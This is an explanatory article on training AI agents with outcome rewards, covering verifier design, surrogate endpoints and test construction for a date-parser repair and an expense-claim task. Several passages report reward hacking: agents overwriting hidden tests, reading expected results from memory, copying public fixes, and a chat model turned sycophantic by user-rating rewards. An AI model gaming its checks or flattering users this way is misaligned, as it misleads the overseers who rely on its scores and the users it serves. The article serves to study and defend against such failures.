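# Outcome-based rewards for training agents on multi-step tasks

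## What an outcome reward is and how an agent learns from it

An outcome reward is a score that a program computes from the final result of an attempt at a task, not from the steps that led to it. Developers use outcome rewards to train AI agents, which are language models that use tools (shell commands, database calls, web pages) over many steps. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts.

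Developers like outcome rewards because a result is often far easier to describe than the steps that lead to it. Nobody can list in advance every command needed to fix an unfamiliar bug, but a competent programmer can usually write a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. However, a test covers only the cases its writer thought of, and the agent learns only from the test result.

### Two example tasks

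Both of these tasks are invented, and small enough to follow in full.

In the bug repair task, an agent must fix a software project's date parser, a function that turns text such as "14 Mar 2025" into a date the computer can work with. A user reports that "29 Feb 2024" produces an error, although 2024 was a leap year. The cause, which the agent has to find for itself, is a table of month lengths that lists 28 days for February in every year. The agent can read and edit the project's files and run shell commands, including the existing tests. These all pass at the start because none of them includes a leap day. The intended outcome is the result the designer wants, whether or not anything measures it. Here, it is a parser that accepts 29 February in leap years and rejects it in other years, with the rest of the project working as before.

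An employee submits an expense claim of €412 for a business trip, with €300 for two hotel nights, €82 for dinner with a client and €30 for a taxi. The company's policy caps hotels at €140 a night and requires a receipt for any item above €25. Only the taxi receipt is missing. The agent can open the claim, search the policy, write entries in the ledger and send messages. At the start, the claim is pending and the ledger has entries for other people but none for this trip. Under the policy, the company owes €362 and should refuse €20 of the hotel bill and the whole taxi fare. The intended outcome is that the agent makes this decision, records it correctly in the ledger, and tells the employee what the company will pay and why it will not pay the rest.

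### One episode, from start to score

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. For the bug repair, it begins when the environment, the software in which the agent acts during training, loads a specific version of the project into an isolated container and shows the model the bug report. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a search for every file that mentions February. The environment runs the command and returns an observation, which is the text the command printed. The command and observation are added to a transcript, and the model uses the whole transcript to write its next call.

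Episodes vary greatly in length. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) allows its terminal agents at most 16 turns, while *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets a much larger model make more than 300 tool calls on a task. In both cases the agent sees only what its commands have printed, but the check can inspect the environment's full state.

The episode ends when the model signals that it has finished or runs out of turns. A check, which papers often call a "verifier", then turns the result into a reward. The check can be a program, a test suite or a grader. In the simplest design, the reward is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the date parser, the check might run tests that the agent has never seen on the agent's final files. For the claim, it might query the ledger.

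The reward should not depend on the model's own report of success. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), for example, the environment computes the score from its own record of what the verifier returned, so a model can't raise its score by claiming that its program works. The environment also needs to reset reliably to its starting state. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, built imitations of the office programs Jira and Confluence and reset the data before scoring each attempt, because tickets created in one attempt could otherwise affect the next.

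### From a score to changed behaviour

A single 1 or 0 means little by itself, since the task may have been trivial or hopeless. A common remedy is to run a group of attempts at the same task and compare them. Suppose the agent tries the bug repair 16 times, the group size that Shrivastava and colleagues used, and 4 attempts pass, for an average reward of 0.25. The training procedure makes everything the model wrote in the 4 passing attempts slightly more probable, and everything it wrote in the other 12 slightly less probable. Tool output stays in the transcript as context, but the standard method does not train the model to produce it. Yang and colleagues instead run one attempt per task at each step and compare its score with one predicted by a second network.

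The model gets no explanation of why an attempt succeeded, so it learns through repetition. Shrivastava and colleagues used the standard method with a reward of 1 or 0 and ran 500 updates on a pool of 8,770 tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on 100 unseen tasks from the same collection rose from 34.2% to 54.9%. Little of the gain carried over to the harder public benchmark TerminalBench-2.0, where the same model improved only from 1.57% to 2.70%.

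Because the score arrives at the end, every step of an attempt shares it. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that such a reward cannot distinguish useful actions from redundant or mistaken ones. The edit that repaired the month table gets the same encouragement as a pointless directory listing. Failed attempts also get the same score, even if one made more progress than another. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. One attempt reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. Another moves the wake-up alarm and switches off one of the others but leaves one on, and both attempts earn 0. Practitioners call a reward sparse when it comes only at the end and is 0 for most episodes. If every attempt in a group fails, the procedure has no differences in score to learn from.

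### Imitation, step rewards and preference models

Developers can also train a model by imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to reproduce transcripts of tasks that a person or a stronger model did well. A company could, for example, train a model on a thousand claims that an experienced clerk handled. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training environments, explain that imitation can use a single good transcript, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ enough to compare. Imitation therefore suits tasks where good transcripts are easy to get and a reliable check is hard to write.

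In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, combining expert demonstrations with reinforcement learning worked better than using either alone. After training on about 15,000 demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 38.5% of the 100 unseen tasks. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for the same reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, as *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes them. For the expense claim, a step reward might credit the agent for opening the policy before it decides. This gives the agent more feedback, but the designer has to decide which steps are good, and a sound but unusual approach can score lower. Some systems combine outcome rewards with rewards for behavior along the way. Vissa and colleagues describe their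 rewards as outcome-level, yet they give small bonuses for reading a record before changing it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a commercial coding agent, describes rewards for correct code alongside penalties for habits such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

Another method, which chatbot developers made familiar, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. If this preference model is given only the reply to the employee and not the ledger, it could score a courteous, well-organised message highly even when the amount in it is wrong.

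### How automatic checks became a standard source of reward

Barber and Denain trace the current wave to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on maths and coding problems with verifiable answers. In November 2024, *Tulu 3*, a report on an open family of language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method kept the RLHF procedure but replaced the preference model with a function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The function compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or tested whether a response met a stated constraint. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

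*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) followed in January with rule-based rewards for maths, code and logic. Its developers did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had found that such models could be exploited in large-scale training. A later training stage brought back learned preferences for helpfulness and safety, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

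A check on a maths model can compare its answer with a known one, whereas a check on an agent has to inspect the codebase or database the agent changed. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues described training a model on 15,000 terminal tasks, each with an instruction, a container, a verifier and a reference solution (a known correct way to complete the task) that the agent never sees. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.0% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. An earlier campaign with a pass/fail reward never improved on the starting model. The successful run rewarded each condition the agent met, but the task collection and other settings had also changed. Barber and Denain name office workflows, such as filing an expense report, as a major growth area.

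### When the check and the intended outcome disagree

A check can be right or wrong about an episode in two ways each. The bug repair supplies an example of all four cases.

| | Intended outcome achieved | Intended outcome not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Check accepts** | Correct accept: the agent adds the leap-year rule, and the tests pass. | **False accept**: the agent gives February 29 days in every year, and the only new test tries "29 Feb 2024". |
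| **Check rejects** | **False reject**: the agent adds the leap-year rule, but a test demands an error message whose wording the bug report never mentioned. | Correct reject: the parser still fails on "29 Feb 2024". |

A false accept rewards an episode that did not achieve the intended outcome, and a false reject withholds the reward from one that did. Both errors can occur with the expense claim. If the check reads only the ledger, it accepts an episode in which the agent records €362 and then writes to the employee that all €412 is on its way. If it looks for a single ledger line of €362, it rejects an episode in which the agent enters €280 under lodging and €82 under meals, even where the company's accounts allow that.

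Both errors occur in practice. *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on building practice tasks for coding agents, cites earlier work on both. Some wrong repairs passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, and some tests were too restrictive for their task. Vissa and colleagues found both errors in one of their own rewards, for a task in which the agent resolves a ticket. The check compared an identifier as a whole number, but the program's interface defines it as text, so a model that followed the interface lost a bonus. The same reward gave 0.25 per tool call up to a maximum of 1, and one attempt got full marks even though it called the same tool nine times.

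During training, a false reject discourages work that the designer wanted, while a false accept encourages work that the designer did not want. Because the update makes rewarded behaviour more probable, a loophole that the agent first finds by luck can become its usual method. This is how reward hacking begins, with the agent raising its measured reward without achieving the intended outcome. The term does not imply that the agent intends to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise describes models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward, and notes that developers now meet the problem in coding tasks.

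OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a classic example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the reward was the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The learning procedure had not malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) later explained that rewarding targets along the way had changed which behaviour was best, and the agent found that behaviour. A reward for finishing would have given the agent nothing for circling, but a beginner that seldom finishes would then have had little to learn from.

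### The choices a designer faces

A designer first chooses the measured outcome, or proxy endpoint, which is the observable result that will stand in for the intended one. For the claim, the amount in the ledger is easy to check, the content of the reply is harder to check, and whether the employee understood it probably can't be measured. The measured outcome also has to cover side effects, which are changes the task did not call for, such as an altered entry in a colleague's account.

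The designer then writes the check, which depends on the field. A check for software mostly runs tests, which must fail the parser that gives every February 29 days without requiring one particular repair. A check for administrative work mostly compares records from before and after the episode. Neither method can easily measure whether the reply explains the missing €50 clearly. A designer may use a model grader for that, which is a language model that scores the outcome, usually against a written list of criteria (a rubric).

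The designer also decides how the check's results translate into reward. The reward can be given only for full success, partly for meeting some of the requirements (such as a correct ledger entry with no reply), or additionally for individual steps. Some errors will remain in the check under any of these schemes, and how much they matter depends on their effect in training. Finding them takes work both before and during training. In an audit, someone carefully judges whether a sampled episode achieved the intended outcome, without relying on the check. Between audits, the designer can look for problems using a held-out check, which is independent of the first and never contributes to the reward. Much of the published evidence comes from coding tasks, so the designer also has to judge how far it supports the same choices for other kinds of work.

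## Deciding which outcome to reward

To choose which outcome to measure, a designer first writes down the intended outcome and then looks at what the environment records. A designer who starts with the recorded data can easily end up rewarding a status field just because it is there.

### From an intention to a list of candidates

The intended outcome should describe the state of the world after the episode. "The agent handles the claim properly" is too vague, because two reasonable people could disagree about whether a given result meets it. For the €412 expense claim, a usable version is that the ledger shows €362 owed to this employee for this trip, no other entry has changed, and the employee has a message that gives the amount and the reasons for refusing the other €50. This version leaves the choice of method to the agent. It also rules out unwanted changes to other entries, a condition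 that is easy to forget.

Next, the designer lists results that a program could measure. Three candidates for the claim are that the company's system marks it as closed, that the ledger shows the correct amount, and that nobody reopens it within 60 days. In this example, the system closes a claim as soon as the agent enters any payment or refusal. The designer can then compare the candidates on five points.

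| | Claim closed | Correct amount paid | No reopening within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closeness to the intention** | Poor: a wrong payment also closes the claim | Good for the decision and the record, but silent on the reply | Mixed: it catches only errors that somebody notices and reports |
| **Delay** | None | None | 60 days |
| **Cost** | Almost nothing | Someone must work out the right amount for every training claim | Little in a live company, but a training environment needs simulated employees |
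| **Coverage** | Every claim | Claims for which the policy gives a definite amount | Every claim, though with little information where nobody looks again |
| **Agent's influence on the measurement** | Complete: any decision closes the claim | Small, if the agent can't see or edit the expected amount | Considerable: the agent can overpay, or write that the decision is final |

The last row matters most, because the agent will learn in training to use whatever influence it has over the outcome. The 60-day measure looks like the most realistic of the three, but an agent rewarded for avoiding reopened claims could do well by paying everyone in full, since an employee who receives €412 instead of €362 has no reason to complain.

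"Correct amount paid" is the best basis for the reward here. A designer who invents the training claims also knows the receipts and the policy, and can easily work out the €362 in advance. The measure doesn't cover the reply or any damage to other entries, so the designer has to add conditions for both. The section on administrative tasks explains how to write such a check against a ledger. The 60-day measure remains useful for monitoring the agent after release.

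### When a stand-in is good enough

Medical researchers have the same problem. A trial that waits for patients to fall ill or die needs many patients and many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, something quicker to observe, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Some justified a surrogate by its correlation with the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter standard, that a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate should also be a valid test for a difference on the true endpoint.

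To make this usable, he required that the surrogate carry some information about the risk of the true endpoint. Once we know a patient's surrogate measurements, also knowing which treatment they received must not improve our estimate of that risk. Tumour shrinkage fails this standard for a cancer drug that is also toxic, because the toxicity affects survival independently of the tumour.

Whether a surrogate meets the standard depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may be a fair surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

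In agent training, the policy takes the place of the treatment. A policy is the agent's way of behaving at a given point in training, or more exactly the probabilities with which it chooses each action. Every update produces a slightly different policy. Write $M=1$ when the check accepts an episode and $Y=1$ when the episode achieves the intended outcome. The counterpart of Prentice's criterion is that, for every policy $\pi$ that training passes through, the chance of true success among accepted episodes stays at the same value $a$, and among rejected episodes at the same value $b$. It follows that

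$$P(Y=1 \mid \pi) = b + (a-b)\,P(M=1 \mid \pi).$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, true success rises whenever the acceptance rate rises. This doesn't require a perfect check, only one whose errors stay in proportion as the agent changes. Pass/fail rewards are a fairly favourable case because Prentice's working criteria match his definition only when the endpoints are binary, as Molenberghs and co-authors (2002) note. They add that the criteria are not straightforward to verify.

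Correlation before training can't establish that $a$ and $b$ will stay constant. Suppose an untrained agent works through 1,000 varied claims and the designer tries "claim closed" as the reward. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before training | After training, if proportions held | After training, as it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims closed | 600 | 980 | 980 |
| Closed claims that the agent handled correctly | 540 (90%) | 882 (90%) | 392 (40%) |
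| Unclosed claims that the agent handled correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True success over all 1,000 claims | 54.0% | 88.2% | 39.2% |

Before training, the correlation between closing a claim and handling it correctly is 0.88, which most people would consider excellent. It arises because the untrained agent often gets lost in the software, and when it manages to reach a decision, it has usually managed to read the policy too. Training then rewards only reaching a decision, so the agent learns to skip the policy and pay whatever the employee asked for. After that, closing a claim is no longer a good sign that the agent handled it correctly.

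### The heart-rhythm trial

A medical case shows that a plausible surrogate can mislead badly. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) explain in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs that restore a regular rhythm. Suppressing the beats looked like a reasonable way to save lives.

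The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by random assignment. According to the trial record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients first took a drug openly, and only those who responded then received either the drug or a placebo, so the trial selected patients whose surrogate had already improved. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators had stopped giving both drugs in April 1989.

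Echt and colleagues could not explain the mechanism behind the extra deaths. Nobody had identified a harmful path in advance, and only a count of deaths revealed that one existed, so reasoning alone may not be enough to validate a measured outcome. CAST also selected less strongly for its surrogate than agent training does. The investigators compared a few existing drugs, whereas a training run makes hundreds of successive changes to the agent, each chosen because it raises the measured outcome.

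### When organisations are paid or ranked by results

Unlike the heart drugs, people can respond to the way they are measured. Two large public programmes show what happened when money or reputation depended on a measured outcome.

The US Job Training Partnership Act funded training for disadvantaged people through more than 600 local centres. A centre's budget could grow by as much as 20 to 30 percent if its trainees did well on measures such as employment and wages, taken when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) asked whether these short-term measures tracked the programme's goal of raising trainees' earnings above what they would have been otherwise. They could estimate that gain because 16 of the centres had randomly admitted some accepted applicants and turned others away as part of an experiment.

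The researchers divided the participants into 43 overlapping subgroups, by characteristics such as age, education and training centre, and compared each subgroup's short-term measures with its gains in earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. The correlation was essentially zero, and many of the relationships were negative. In one comparison, the hourly wage at the end of the programme accounted for about 3% of the variation in earnings gains. Measuring three months later usually made the prediction worse. One likely reason is that good training leads some people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first.

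This suggests a badly chosen measure more than cheating. Critics had mostly worried about "cream skimming", where centres pick applicants who will look good on the measures, but Heckman and colleagues found that it made little difference to the programme's efficiency. Caseworkers at one centre in Texas even favoured applicants with poor earnings prospects, against their incentives. The most favourable earlier study they found was of a programme that trained fairly similar people for a single occupation, which suggests that quick measures work better for narrow tasks.

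English health-service targets produced clearer cases of gaming. From 2001 the government published star ratings for health organisations, and managers with poor results risked dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes large reported improvements. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital admission. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, which had no such ratings, 10% and 22% of waiting patients had waited that long.

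Some of this improvement existed only in the records. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to fall below the limit. In 2004/05 the official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

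Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. They propose independent audits, unannounced visits and some uncertainty about exactly what the inspectors will measure. They don't recommend abandoning targets, since the alternatives have well-known problems too.

### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

The eye hospital is an example of a problem that the economists Holmström and Milgrom analysed in 1991. In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. For example, a clerk might both record claims and explain decisions to employees, where the company can count correct records but can't judge explanations. Suppose that each hour the clerk spends on one task leaves one hour less for the other, and that the clerk will willingly do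 a certain amount of work for a fixed wage.

Under a fixed wage, the clerk has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the company asks. If the company pays a bonus per correct record, every hour spent on explanations costs the clerk money, so the clerk shifts time to records. When the explanations are essential, the company can do better with a fixed wage and no bonus. Adding measures doesn't necessarily help. Bevan and Hood summarise the result by saying that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones will avoid significant distortion.

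If an agent has a limited number of turns and its reward covers the ledger but not the reply, any turn it spends on the reply can't raise its reward. But the two parts don't always compete. Working out the correct amount for the ledger may also help the agent write a better explanation.

The fixed-wage remedy transfers poorly to training agents, because an agent that gets the same reward for every attempt learns nothing from those attempts. A fixed wage relies on an employee who already wants to do a reasonable job. The nearest equivalent is to start from a model that already handles claims decently, perhaps through imitation, and to limit how much training on the measured part of the work can change it.

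Other differences help the designer in some ways and hurt in others. An agent in training has no career to protect. It can't choose easy clients if the designer assigns the tasks, though it could if the reward let it pass difficult claims to a human without penalty. The Texas caseworkers kept their own priorities despite the incentives, but training changes the agent's tendencies, so a designer shouldn't count on similar resistance. But the designer can reset the environment, inspect every record and repeat the same claim many times, which no health inspector can do.

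### What the theory of hackable proxies rules out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. They write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy earns under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average under another. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

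$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward $J_1$ is hackable with respect to the true reward $J_2$ if some change in behaviour would improve the measured result but worsen the real one, and unhackable if no such change exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. This proxy never ranks a worse list above a better one, though it sometimes gives them equal scores.

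This safety disappears once the robot's choices can be random. One robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first earns more from the proxy, 1 point against 0.5, but gives the owner less value, 1 point against 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of available policies includes a region in which the action probabilities can vary slightly in every direction, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums never rank two policies in the region in opposite orders, they must produce the same ranking, unless one of them is constant. The result still holds when only policies that score close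 to the best possible on the proxy are considered, because that set also contains such a region.

The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies. A useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, provided the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this condition as a correction to the original theorem.

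A language model chooses its words by probability, so a designer can't rely on the finite case. The first theorem may not apply exactly either, because a model with a fixed set of parameters can't produce every conceivable policy. Even where it applies, the theorem proves that a harmful change of behaviour exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts disagreements of any size, and cases where the proxy undervalues good behaviour. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if the proxy gives no credit for doing so.

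*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a more forgiving definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. They begin with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a designer wants to know. In the invented claims example, the proxy would be hackable if an agent that closes as many claims as possible handled fewer than 54% of them correctly.

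### User reactions as the measured outcome

A user's rating costs little to collect, arrives quickly and covers tasks that nobody can write a test for. But the agent can strongly influence the rating, because it writes the message that the user rates.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term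 feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations before release missed the problem and that some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but that the company released the update because users in a trial reacted favourably. That trial was not an independent check, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own and concerns a conversational model, so it doesn't establish how large the effect would be for an agent that works on records or code.

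However, the mechanism is easy to imagine there. The employee in the expense claim would presumably give a better rating for €412 than for €362. A programmer who reported the failure on "29 Feb 2024" may accept a repair that adds a 29th day to every February, because the reported date now works. Acceptance shows that the edit looked right to that person at the time.

User reactions are a reasonable outcome to reward when the designer wants to improve users' opinions, such as how easy they find a reply to read. In other cases, reactions are more useful for finding problems. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a designer can investigate these cases without including the rating in the reward.

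### Outcomes that arrive too late

The standard training method scores attempts by the current version of the agent before each update. If each of 500 updates required a 60-day wait to see whether anyone reopened the claims, the run would take about 82 years. A late outcome therefore can't be the direct reward, but it can help developers choose and correct the reward.

Sometimes the designer can trigger the late event early. For example, a test can give the parser the next leap day, 29 February 2028, today. Similarly, a training environment can run the ledger's month-end reconciliation as soon as the agent finishes. It also helps to know why claims come back. If the usual causes are wrong amounts, entries under the wrong trip and unclear refusals, the check can look for each immediately.

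Past records can help find those causes. A company that knows which of last year's claims came back can test whether an early measure would have predicted it. However, this shows only a correlation for claims that human clerks handled, and a trained agent may make different mistakes. Heckman and colleagues recommend long-term studies to find which short-run measures are strongly related to the long-run goal. To study an agent this way, the company could randomly assign new claims to the agent or to the existing process and compare the results after the 60 days.

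As part of the comparison, the designer should audit some claims that nobody reopened, because employees who were overpaid rarely report it. The designer should also repeat the comparison after substantial further training, since a relationship that held for one version of the agent may not hold for the next. If the agent's ledger scores have improved but more of its claims are being reopened, the designer should correct the outcome measure before training on it again.

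## Checking outcomes in software tasks

A check for a software repair must show that the reported fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, uses a separate group of tests for each. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. The regression tests pass before and after the fix. The agent sees neither group, and a repair counts only if it passes every test in both.

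### From the agent's files to a reward

It is risky to run the tests in the container where the agent worked, because the agent may have edited a test, changed a library or left a program running. A safer grading program works on a clean copy:

1. It copies the agent's changes to the source code out of the agent's container.
2. It starts a new container with the original project and applies those changes.
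3. It restores the existing test files and test settings, then adds the hidden tests.
4. It runs both groups of tests under a time limit.
5. It gives a reward of 1 if every listed test passes, and 0 otherwise.

The agent can write its own tests, which is good practice, but they don't affect the reward. A repair that relies on a newly installed library will fail in the clean container, so the instructions should specify whether the agent may add one.

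The designer sorts the tests into the two groups by running them on the unrepaired code and again on the reference solution. Some old tests may fail on the reference solution because they pass only when the code has the faulty behaviour, and these belong in neither group.

Software that checks test results can also misread them. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined how SWE-bench extracts test names from the text that a test run prints. When the entry for one test in Django, a web framework, ran over two lines, SWE-bench recorded the test's name as "Regression for #9362". *UTBoost* found errors in the test lists for about 54% of tasks in both SWE-bench Lite (a subset of 300 tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks vetted by software developers). A corrected program exposed wrong patches, or sets of code changes, that the original had marked as passing, 64 in Lite and 79 in Verified.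 A designer can avoid most of these extraction errors by having the test software write its results to a structured file.

### Keeping the agent away from the answers

An agent can pass tests without completing the task if it can read them and write code that works only for those inputs, or if it can edit them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that agents could edit the tests in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive that the agent could reach, and the agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite files without the password. It could therefore replace the tests with a trivial one and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

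The simplest protection is to add the hidden tests only after the episode has ended. However, the agent's code still runs during grading and may find the answers then. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write small programs for graphics processors, ran the reference program first, in the same process as the model's program. Zhu and colleagues explain that the correct results stayed in the processor's memory, where the model's program could read them. A grader can avoid this by keeping the expected results in a separate process and comparing them with the agent's output there.

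Tasks from public projects can leak the answer in another way, because the original fix is public too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The agent's copy of the project should therefore exclude commits made after the bug report. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an agent downloading the original fix from the internet, which is a reason to restrict network access as well.

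### Unreliable tests and time limits

Some tests, which programmers call flaky, pass on one run and fail on the next although the code hasn't changed. Their results may depend on the time of day, random numbers or the order in which the tests run. OpenAI also found tests whose results depended on the operating system or Python version.

Even rare random test failures add up because a repair must pass every test. Suppose a project has 50 tests that each fail at random 1% of the time. A correct repair passes them all with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$, so the check rejects about 39% of correct repairs. Finding these tests by repetition is slow, since the designer would need to run the reference solution about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing a particular one fail. Removing the cause is usually better, for example by using a fixed clock and random seed. Rerunning each failed test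 once would reduce the wrongful rejections in this example to about 0.5%, but it would also give a second chance to a repair that works only some of the time.

A time limit is necessary because the agent's code may never finish. Zhu and colleagues criticise the fixed limits in SWE-Lancer's tests, which can produce different results on a slow machine. The designer can time the reference solution on the slowest machine in use and allow several times as long. If the container fails to start, the grader should discard the episode, because a reward of 0 would penalise the agent for an infrastructure fault.

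### Building the check for the date parser

For the leap-day bug, a designer might begin with three tests.

| Input | Correct result | Unrepaired parser |
|---|---|---|
| "29 Feb 2024" | 29 February 2024 | Fails the test |
| "29 Feb 2023" | Error | Passes the test |
| "14 Mar 2025" | 14 March 2025 | Passes the test |

These tests catch a repair that adds a 29th day to February every year, but they accept one that does so in every year divisible by 4. The second repair is wrong because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2100 will not be one. The bug report doesn't include this rule, but it is fair to test for it because "leap year" has an established meaning.

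The designer can catch more mistakes by generating inputs automatically. The correct answer for each input can come from the reference solution or a well-tested calendar library. Combining the days 1 to 31, the 12 months and the years 2000 to 2399 gives 148,800 dates, many of them invalid. Only three of these, 29 February in 2100, 2200 and 2300, expose the divisible-by-4 mistake. A random sample of 1,000 dates has only about a 2% chance of including any of the three. Parsing a date takes so little computing that the check can try all 148,800. For a function with too many possible inputs, the designer should concentrate on boundaries, such as the last day of each month and the century years.

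Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches mistakes. The designer makes many deliberately broken versions of the reference solution, known as mutants, and counts how many fail at least one test:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{broken versions that the tests catch}}{\text{all altered versions} - \text{versions that still behave correctly}}$$

Software can make the alterations automatically, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". The designer can also add mistakes that an agent is likely to make. Suppose there are ten altered parsers, and one replaces "the day is greater than the month's length" with "the day is at least the month's length plus one". These conditions are equivalent for whole numbers, so that parser still works, and the calculation includes only the other nine, which are broken.

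| Broken version | Three example tests | With the generated dates added |
|---|---|---|
| February always has 28 days | Caught | Caught |
| February always has 29 days | Caught | Caught |
| "Mar" and "May" are swapped | Caught | Caught |
| The parser rejects the last day of every month | Caught | Caught |
| Only 2024 is a leap year | Missed | Caught |
| Every year divisible by 4 is a leap year | Missed | Caught |
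| No century year is a leap year, not even 2000 | Missed | Caught |
| April has 31 days | Missed | Caught |
| The parser accepts day 0 | Missed | Missed |
| **Mutation score** | **4/9 = 44%** | **8/9 = 89%** |

The remaining miss occurs because the generator never produces a day below 1. Adding days 0 and 32 fixes this. But even a score of 100% would cover only the mistakes on the list.

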